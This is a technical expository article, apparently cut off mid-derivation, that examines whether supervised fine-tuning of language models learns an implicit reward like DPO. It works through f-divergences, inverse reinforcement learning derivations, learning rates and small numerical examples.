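# Supervised fine-tuning as implicit reward learning, and what follows for learning rates and divergences

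## How supervised fine-tuning and preference training work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model by training it to reproduce example answers. Developers usually follow it with preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT learns an implicit reward, as the preference method Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does. They also argue that ordinary SFT does not effectively penalize moving away from the original model, and infer that developers should use smaller learning rates or change the loss.

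### The usual order of training

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Researchers also call a language model a policy.

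Pretraining produces the base model, which mostly just continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris. Lambert describes a recipe from the early ChatGPT period in which SFT used about 10,000 examples. Developers then trained a reward model, which scores answers, on human comparisons of answers to about 100,000 prompts, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well. DPO combines those last two steps into one.

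In *Olmo 3*, a current open example, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) take a base model through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They report gains at each stage for their reasoning model. Developers don't always follow this order. The Olmo 3 team also trained a variant by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Most of these recipes still start with SFT.

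### The SFT loss

The training data for SFT are prompts paired with demonstrations, example responses that stand in for the behaviour of an expert. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $t$ counts the tokens of each response.

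SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different data and with the prompt masked, so that only the response tokens count. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, in which a system copies an expert's actions without any reward signal. In both, errors compound because one mistake puts the system in a situation that the expert never demonstrated.

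Minimising this loss also minimises a distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Write $p_E$ for the distribution from which the demonstrations come. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p_E) + \mathrm{KL}(p_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

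where $H(p_E)$ is the entropy of the demonstrations, a measure of how varied they are. Training cannot change that term, so every reduction in the loss is an equal reduction in the KL divergence.

This direction is the forward KL, which averages over the demonstrations. It becomes very large when the experts often give an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_E)$, averages over the model's own answers and becomes large when the model produces answers the experts almost never would. A real dataset often has one response per prompt, and the identity then applies to that dataset rather than to the experts. The exact minimum would then be a model that recites its training set, which is one reason it matters how far training goes.

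Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and A is the answer in 90% of the demonstrations. The reference model is the frozen model from which researchers measure change, which for SFT is the base model. Here it gives each answer 50%. If the policy gives A probability $p$, the loss is $-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$. It starts at 0.693, at $p = 0.5$, and reaches its minimum of 0.325 at $p = 0.9$. The minimum is the entropy of the demonstrations, and the drop of 0.368 is the forward KL from the demonstrations to the reference model.

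That loss has no term for the base model's 50/50 split. If the base model had given A only 1%, the minimum would still be at 90%, but training would have to change the model more to reach it.

### Reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on language models usually maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ minus a charge for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

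The KL here averages over the policy's own answers, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models are reliable only near the kind of text that people judged, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives much the same reasons, and adds that the penalty makes the optimisation problem well-posed.

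This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is proportional to the reference model times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta}$. That average equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The argument lets $\pi$ be any distribution at all, so a network with finitely many weights may only come close.

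Rafailov and colleagues then solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts every answer's reward equally and doesn't affect which answer is better. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference, is the implicit reward. For a policy that has moved from 50/50 to 90/10, the implicit reward is $0.588\beta$ for A and $-1.609\beta$ for B, a gap of $2.197\beta$, or $\beta\ln 9$. Substituting this gap into the closed form recovers the 90/10 policy for any value of $\beta$.

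So the formula yields an implicit reward for any policy that gives some probability to the same answers as the reference model, regardless of how the policy was trained. This includes models trained with SFT. The dispute is over whether the implicit reward explains anything about SFT that the forward KL does not.

### From implicit reward to DPO

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

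$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Substituting the expression for the reward makes $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, because both answers share a prompt. This matters in practice, since computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Fitting the result to a dataset of comparisons by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, which for a single comparison is

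$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

$h$ measures how much more strongly the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than the reference model does, and $\beta h$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Training minimises this loss averaged over all comparisons.

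Training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without that weighting.

Suppose people compare A with B and prefer A 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO ends at 90/10, the same as SFT on demonstrations that are 90% A. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives B a probability of about three in ten billion, because the weaker penalty lets the policy move much further for the same reward gap. SFT's result doesn't depend on $\beta$, since $\beta$ is not in its loss.

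The reference model in DPO is the SFT model. When none is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute by maximising the likelihood of the preferred answers. DPO therefore does not penalise the distance the model moved from the base model during SFT, which is why Wang and colleagues care about that distance.

### f-divergences and convex conjugates

Wang and colleagues derive their result from a wider family of distances, of which the KL divergence is one member. An f-divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by taking the ratio of their probabilities for each outcome, passing it through a convex (bowl-shaped) function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and averaging under $Q$:

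$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

Different functions $f$ penalise different mismatches. Each has a convex conjugate,

$$f^*(t) = \sup_u \left\{ut - f(u)\right\}$$

which is the greatest height by which a straight line of slope $t$ through the origin rises above the curve $f$. Conjugates are useful because they turn a divergence into a search over scoring functions. As Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, set out, following earlier work,

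$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sup_T \left\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[T(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f^*(T(y))]\right\}$$

if $T$ may be any function; a restricted choice of $T$ gives a lower bound. The best $T$ is $f'(p/q)$, so it scores highest the outcomes that $P$ produces too often relative to $Q$. Nowozin and colleagues used this to train image generators against a scoring network. Wang and colleagues let $P$ be the model and $Q$ the expert, and call $-T$ a reward.

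The table lists five members of the family. In the last column, $P$ is the reference model from the two-answer example and $Q$ is the demonstrations.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f^*(t)$ | Range of $t$ for this formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $t$ | $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ | 0.400 |
| KL from $P$ to $Q$ | $u\log u$ | $e^{t-1}$ | all $t$ | 0.511 |
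| KL from $Q$ to $P$ | $-\log u$ | $-1-\log(-t)$ | $t<0$ | 0.368 |
| Pearson chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $\tfrac14t^2+t$ | $t\ge-2$ | 1.778 |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt u-1)^2$ | $\tfrac{t}{1-t}$ | $t<1$ | 0.211 |

With the model as $P$, the function $-\log u$ gives the forward KL, which SFT minimises directly. Wang and colleagues instead derive SFT from total variation. The definitions of the conjugates include the ranges of $t$. For total variation, the conjugate equals $t$ only between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For Pearson, Nowozin and colleagues list every real $t$, but because probability ratios cannot be negative, the conjugate stays at $-1$ when $t$ is below $-2$. Their paper also swaps the integrals for the Pearson and Neyman divergences relative to the functions $f$ beside them, and Wang and colleagues reproduce the Pearson line. The functions and conjugates still match.

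### What a learning rate does

Training lowers a loss in many small steps, each of which changes the weights in a direction given by the gradient, the slope of the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and updates the weight by

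$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. The ratio seldom exceeds one, so $\alpha$ is roughly the most that any weight can move in a step. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant, $\beta$ for instance, scales the top and the bottom of the ratio alike and leaves the step almost unchanged.

The learning rate does not change where the loss is lowest. In the two-answer example, a lower rate still leads to 90% given enough steps, whereas a penalty would move the minimum. Over a fixed number of steps, however, the rate limits how far the weights can move. Wang and colleagues run SFT on UltraChat-200K, a set of roughly 200,000 conversations, in batches of 128, so one pass takes about 1,560 steps. At a constant rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, no weight could move much more than 0.03 in that time.

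Wang and colleagues say the most commonly used learning rates are 2e-5 for SFT and 5e-7 for DPO, a fortyfold difference. Other published rates are of a similar order but vary considerably. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses 2e-5 for SFT on mathematics and 1e-5 on code. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trains a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 3e-5 for SFT and 2.5e-6 for DPO, and *WildTrace* (2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at 8e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for DPO.

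Lambert attributes Olmo 3's higher SFT learning rates partly to packing, which fits several examples into each training sequence and so makes the batches effectively larger. It is therefore hard to tell whether a rate of 2e-5 is large or small without knowing the batch size and the number of steps. Rather than rely on a default, Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training several times over a range of learning rates.

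## The case that supervised fine-tuning learns a reward

The log-ratio formula gives any fine-tuned model an implicit reward, whether or not it was trained with SFT. The view that SFT learns a reward rests on the stronger claim that the SFT loss can be derived by solving a problem in which the reward is the unknown. Two groups published such derivations in 2025. Both use ideas from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it.

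### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many such rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Observing an expert therefore cannot determine the reward without a further assumption.

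Maximum-entropy methods, which date from 2008, supply one. They assume that the expert chooses with some randomness, and that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward to expect from it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write the general problem as

$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the expert's behaviour, $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy and $\psi$ is a charge on the reward function itself. A good reward makes the expert score as well as possible against the best competing policy, when competitors also earn a bonus for randomness.

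Solving this directly means training a new policy every time the reward changes. Garg and colleagues avoid that by learning a single function, the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later entropy bonuses. Both the policy and the reward follow from it:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

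Here $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is the value function, the expected future reward from a state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less when it is below one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

Garg and colleagues also show that the regulariser $\psi$ determines which distance between expert and policy the method minimises. Restricting rewards to a bounded range gives total variation, and penalising the square of the reward gives the chi-squared divergence. In their experiments, total variation was less effective than chi-squared.

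Text generation fits this framework. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The dynamics are known exactly, because appending a token such as "is" to "The color of the sky" always leads to the same new state. The reward is the only missing part, and it has to come from data.

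Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IQ-Learn to language models and rewrote its loss so that SFT appears inside it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The expression inside the square is the implicit reward of a token, because $V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)$. So the loss is SFT plus a penalty on large rewards, and setting $\lambda=0$ recovers ordinary SFT. In tests on T5 and PaLM 2 models, the full loss matched or beat SFT on tasks such as summarisation and school mathematics, and the models gave more varied answers. On this account, SFT is the unpenalised member of a family of reward-learning methods.

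### From distribution matching to the SFT loss

Wang and colleagues start from the same family but bring in the base model. They work with the state-action distribution $\mu_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\rho_\pi(s)$, where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy reaches state $s$. For a language model, this is how often it writes a certain stretch of text and then continues with a certain token. Their objective is to match the expert's distribution $\mu_E$ while staying near the base model:

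$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Earlier methods used an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus suits language models poorly, because it favours spreading probability over the whole vocabulary and could damage what the base model learned in pretraining. A KL penalty allows variety only among text that is already reasonably likely under the base model.

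The next step uses the convex conjugate $f^*$ to rewrite the divergence as a search over scoring functions. Wang and colleagues write the score as $-r$, so the best $r$, which they call a reward, is highest for what the expert does more often than the model:

$$D_f(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E) = \max_r\big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[f^*(-r)]\big\}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives a minimum over policies of a maximum over rewards. Wang and colleagues then exchange the two. The exchange relies on the problem having a saddle point, which they justify by the convexity of $f^*$ and by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy term and a term linear in the policy. The result is their main theorem, that the original objective equals

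$$-\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[f^*(-r)] + \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

What began as a search for a policy is now a search for a reward, with the policy responding optimally to each candidate.

The inner maximum is the problem of maximising a reward under a KL penalty, which has a closed-form solution. Its value is $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt, which is the quantity $\beta\log Z(x)$ under another name. The optimal policy and the reward satisfy

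$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_T)$$

where $s_T$ is the state at the end of the response. This is the implicit reward that DPO uses, plus terms for the values at the two ends. Because of the closed form, Wang and colleagues do not need to train a policy for each candidate reward.

It remains to choose a divergence. Wang and colleagues choose total variation and take its conjugate to be $f^*(t)=t$, so that $f^*(-r)=-r$. The problem becomes

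$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r]-V^*(s_0)$$

which asks for a reward that is high on the demonstrations compared with what the best policy could earn. Substituting the expression for $r$ cancels $V^*(s_0)$ and leaves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-V(s_T)\big]$$

The base model is frozen, so its log-probability is a constant, and Wang and colleagues treat the value after the last token as a constant too. Dropping both terms leaves $\beta$ times the log-probability of the demonstrations, which is the SFT objective. The weakest step is setting the conjugate equal to $t$, which holds only over a limited range.

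A shorter argument reaches the same objective without any f-divergence. Suppose the expert is the optimal policy for some unknown reward under a KL penalty, so that the expert gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Apart from the fixed term $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[r(x,y)-V^*(s_0)\big]$$

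Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood means maximising this expression, which is the same problem that Wang and colleagues reach with total variation. Writing the reward in terms of the policy turns the problem into SFT. The DPO derivation has the same steps: modelling how the data depend on a reward, writing down the likelihood, and replacing the reward with a log-ratio.

This is an old idea in a new setting. *LC-ERD* (2026) is a recent restatement, in which maximum-likelihood training is the dual of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This version of the case for reward learning is harder to fault because it doesn't limit the size of the reward. But without that limit, almost any expert is optimal for some reward, so the assumption about the expert rules out very little.

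### How the reward changes during training

Wang and colleagues begin the derivation with Assumption 1, which sets the initial reward equal to the value of the prompt, $V_\pi(s_0)$, and the values of all later states to zero. The initial policy is then optimal for the initial reward. Before training, the policy is the base model, so every log-ratio is zero and all answers to a prompt have the same reward. Only the KL penalty then varies between policies, and it is lowest at the base model.

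On this view, SFT changes the reward and the policy together from there, and the policy is always optimal for the current reward. The table shows these changes in the two-answer example, where 90% of the demonstrations are A. Rewards are in units of $\beta$ and leave out the constant that both answers share.

| Probability of A | SFT loss | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap | Average reward of demonstrations |
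|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.441 | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.847 | 0.252 |
| 90% (SFT minimum) | 0.325 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 2.197 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.470 | 0.683 | −3.912 | 4.595 | 0.224 |

In every row, the average reward of the demonstrations equals the fall in the SFT loss since the start. This holds for any dataset, because the implicit reward is the policy's log-probability minus the base model's. Lowering the SFT loss is therefore the same as raising the demonstrations' average implicit reward. Raising the probability of A past 90% lowers that average, because the drop in reward on the tenth of the demonstrations that are B outweighs the gain on the rest. B's reward falls because the two probabilities must sum to one, not because any demonstration marks B as a bad answer.

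Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary SFT, like DPO, is a special case of finding an implicit reward. They also conclude that the base model drops out of the gradient. Their objective starts with an explicit penalty for deviating from the base model, but the final formula contains the base model only as $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is constant with respect to the policy.

The penalty can vanish through a series of equalities because the reward is free to grow until it offsets the penalty for any departure from the base model. Suppose the base model had given A only 1%. SFT would still end at 90%, and the implicit rewards would be $\ln(0.9/0.01)=4.500$ for A and $\ln(0.1/0.99)=-2.293$ for B. The gap between them would be 6.792, about three times the earlier gap of 2.197.

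Wang and colleagues propose two ways to limit how far SFT moves the model. One is to lower the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama 3 8B and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral 7B. The other is to use losses from other divergences that keep the reference model in the gradient. They call the lower learning rate a heuristic, and its support has to come from experiments because the mathematics does not yield a learning rate.

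### The derivation through IQ-Learn

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, reach SFT without total variation and without a reference model. They treat generation as a sequence of token choices with no discount, so $\gamma=1$, and put no charge on the reward. Once the policy is optimal for $Q$, the IQ-Learn objective for a response of $H$ tokens is

$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)-V(s_0)\right]$$

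For a response of two tokens, the expression inside the average is

$$Q(s_0,a_0)-V(s_1)+Q(s_1,a_1)-V(s_2)-V(s_0)$$

Now pair each $Q$ with the value of its own state:

$$\big[Q(s_0,a_0)-V(s_0)\big]+\big[Q(s_1,a_1)-V(s_1)\big]-V(s_2)$$

The value at the end of the response is zero, and each bracket is the log-probability of a token, since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The brackets sum to the log-probability of the whole response, whatever its length, so maximising $J^*$ is exactly SFT.

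This proof is cleaner than the one through total variation. The values still cancel when $\gamma$ is below one, if the average over the demonstrations uses the same discount. The result is then a form of SFT that gives later tokens less weight.

Garg and colleagues had come close to this in 2021. Their loss for training on a fixed dataset already consists of $-(Q-V)$, the negative log-probability, plus a charge for the squared reward. Li and colleagues remove the charge and prove that on text, without a discount, the remainder is the SFT loss. They also obtain a reward for each token, where DPO's usual formula gives one for the whole response:

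$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

Summing over the response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(s_0)$. The base model does not appear because this version regularises the policy with entropy. In the two-answer example, the rewards are $\ln 0.9=-0.105$ and $\ln 0.1=-2.303$, plus the shared constant $V(s_0)$. Their gap is again 2.197, but only because the base model gave A and B equal probability.

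If the base model gives A just 1%, the reward gap is 6.792 in the KL version and 2.197 in the entropy version. For answers of equal length, an entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a model that gives every answer the same probability, so it does not depend on the base model's probabilities. Both derivations lead to the same loss and the same policy, but they assign that policy different rewards. The reward SFT has learned therefore depends on which penalty we assume the expert faced, and the demonstrations do not determine that.

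*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to any language model trained by standard next-token prediction, and proves that the model's reward is equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. This extension is expected, since pretraining uses the same loss as SFT. But if pretraining also teaches a reward, the reference model already assigns different rewards to different answers before SFT begins, whereas in Wang and colleagues' version its reward is the same for every answer by construction.

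### How SFT and DPO rewards add up

Measuring reward against the base model has the practical advantage that the changes from successive stages of training can be added together. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) takes the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base model and adds it to the log-probabilities of a larger base model, which then behaves more like a fine-tuned one. The method applies to any fine-tuned model, including Vicuna, which was trained by SFT alone on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

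For a model that goes through SFT and then DPO, the sum is an identity:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}$$

The terms on the right are the SFT reward and the DPO reward, each divided by its own $\beta$, up to constants that depend only on the prompt. The finished model is therefore optimal for the sum of these scaled rewards, with the base model as the reference model.

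Suppose the model that reached 90% by SFT is then trained using DPO with $\beta=1$, on comparisons in which people prefer A to B 75% of the time. DPO widens the gap by $\ln 3=1.099$, to a total of $2.197+1.099=3.296$, or $\ln 27$, so the model gives A a probability of 27/28, about 96.4%. DPO applied directly to the base model would have given A 75%. If SFT had overshot to 99%, DPO would have raised it to 99.7%, because DPO adds to whatever gap SFT produced and has no term that would correct it.

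How much of the SFT reward survives in practice depends on $\beta$ and on how far DPO runs. Wang and colleagues set $\beta=0.01$ for DPO, so the same comparisons require a DPO log-ratio gap of $1.099/0.01$, or about 110, which is about 50 times the SFT gap of 2.197. A DPO run that reached its optimum would outweigh most differences between SFT models. Real runs usually stop earlier, and when each pair of answers has a single label, the DPO loss has no finite minimum. The starting point can matter a good deal in that case, but the addition rule alone doesn't determine how much.

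SFT and DPO can both represent a reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, but they have little else in common. SFT learns from demonstrations, and its likelihood treats each one as the expert's choice among all possible responses, weighted by their probability under the reference model. DPO learns from comparisons, and its likelihood describes a judge's choice between two given responses. The reference model is the base model for SFT and the SFT model for DPO.

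The difference in likelihoods also explains why $\beta$ matters so much in DPO but drops out of SFT. In SFT, $\beta$ sets both the expert's randomness and the strength of the penalty, so changing it rescales the reward without changing the policy. In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model fixes the judge's randomness, and $\beta$ controls only how far the policy moves for a given reward. Wang and colleagues' claim that SFT learns a reward function identical to that of DPO therefore holds only for the function's form. SFT infers the reward from how often experts write an answer and DPO from how often judges prefer it, and nothing in either derivation makes the resulting rewards agree.

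Wang and colleagues' attempts to combine SFT and DPO suggest that the rewards the two methods learn can diverge. Because both stages model an implicit reward, they tried minimising the two losses together, but every configuration gave poor results. They also split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between them. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how often a model's answers beat those of a reference system, the win rate was 5.3% after the first SFT stage and 7.0% after the first DPO stage. In the next three rounds, it was 5.1% after SFT and 11.3% after DPO, then 8.9% and 12.9%, then 8.4% and 8.2%. Every return to SFT lowered the win rate, and two of the three lowered it by more than the preceding DPO stage had raised it.

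This happens because the SFT loss has no reference term. DPO adds to the model it starts from, but the SFT loss has the same minimum wherever training begins. In the two-answer example, another round of SFT would pull the model from 96.4% back to 90%. The log-ratios would still add up, with the new SFT stage contributing a gap of $-1.099$ that exactly cancels DPO's.

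## The case that it is only maximum likelihood

On the simplest view, SFT is only maximum likelihood, meaning that training picks the model that makes the demonstrations most probable. The minimum is the same wherever training begins, and the implicit reward restates the result in different terms. People who hold this view can accept every equation that links SFT to a reward, but they deny that the link is evidence of a lost KL penalty or a guide to how far SFT should move a model.

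The calculations below that test Wang and colleagues' derivation are the author's own checks. The theorems they rely on are published.

### The missing bound on the reward

Wang and colleagues derive SFT by taking the conjugate of total variation to be $f^*(t)=t$, which holds only for $-\tfrac12\le t\le\tfrac12$. The function $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ is V-shaped, and its right arm has slope $\tfrac12$. If a line through the origin has slope $t>\tfrac12$, its height above that arm grows without limit as $u$ increases, so the conjugate is infinite for those values of $t$. Nowozin and colleagues warn that the scoring function must stay within the permitted range, and they ensure this by passing the network's output through $\tfrac12\tanh$.

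The reward is $r=-t$, so no reward can fall below −½. Because probability ratios cannot be negative, the conjugate stays at −½ for any reward above ½, so such a reward earns no extra credit. Two answers can therefore differ in reward by at most 1. The bounded rewards of Garg and colleagues lead to the same limit. Rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ give $2R_{\max}$ times total variation, which equals total variation when $R_{\max}=\tfrac12$.

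For most of their proof, Wang and colleagues take the minimum only over rewards in the permitted range. They omit this restriction from the last line and from the theorem, and their list of conjugates gives $t$ for total variation with no range. They then replace the reward with $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which can be any size.

Using $f^*(t)=t$ for every $t$ amounts to choosing a different divergence. Taking the conjugate a second time recovers the function it came from:

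$$f(u)=\sup_t\{ut-t\}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u=1\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This divergence is zero when the model matches the expert exactly and infinite for any mismatch, however small. Wang and colleagues' starting objective then becomes

$$\min_\pi\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_\pi=\mu_E$$

In words, the problem is to stay as close as possible to the reference model while reproducing the demonstrations exactly. Only one policy meets that condition, so the reference model has no effect on the policy SFT arrives at. In the two-answer example, the KL penalty is $0.368\beta$ if the base model gave A 50% and $3.821\beta$ if it gave A 1%, but the trained model gives A 90% in both cases.

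Maximum likelihood is the dual of this problem. A dual problem assigns a multiplier to each constraint and optimizes over the multipliers, which here are the rewards. Each multiplier measures how fast the minimum KL changes as its constraint changes. With $\beta=1$, the reward gap between A and B is 2.197. Requiring a match to 89% instead of 90% would lower the KL by about 0.021, close to 2.197 times the change of 0.01.

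In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved the corresponding result for an entropy bonus. If the cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) is unregularized, learning a cost from the expert and training a policy on it reproduces the expert's state-action distribution exactly, and the costs are the dual variables of the constraint that the two distributions match. The result also applies to Li and colleagues' derivation through IQ-Learn, where the reward is unregularized too.

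Ho and Ermon preferred to relax the constraint that a policy match the expert's behaviour exactly, for instance by allowing only a limited class of cost functions. The expert's behaviour is available only as a finite sample, so most situations never appear in it, and a policy that matched the sample exactly could never enter them.

A looser constraint would also make the solution depend on the reference model again. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives 50%, 25% and 25%, and the demonstrations are 90% A, 10% B and no C. If the policy has to match only the frequency of A, the one closest to the reference model gives A 90% and B and C 5% each, because B and C are equally likely under the reference model. Matching all three frequencies would give B 10% and C nothing.

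### What the bound would have changed

With true total variation, the penalty does restrain the model. While the probability $p$ of A is below 0.9, the distance from the demonstrations is $0.9-p$, and the full objective in the two-answer example is

$$(0.9-p)+\beta\big[p\ln 2p+(1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\big]$$

Each small increase in $p$ reduces the first term by the same amount, but the second rises more and more steeply. The two effects balance at

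$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\beta}}$$

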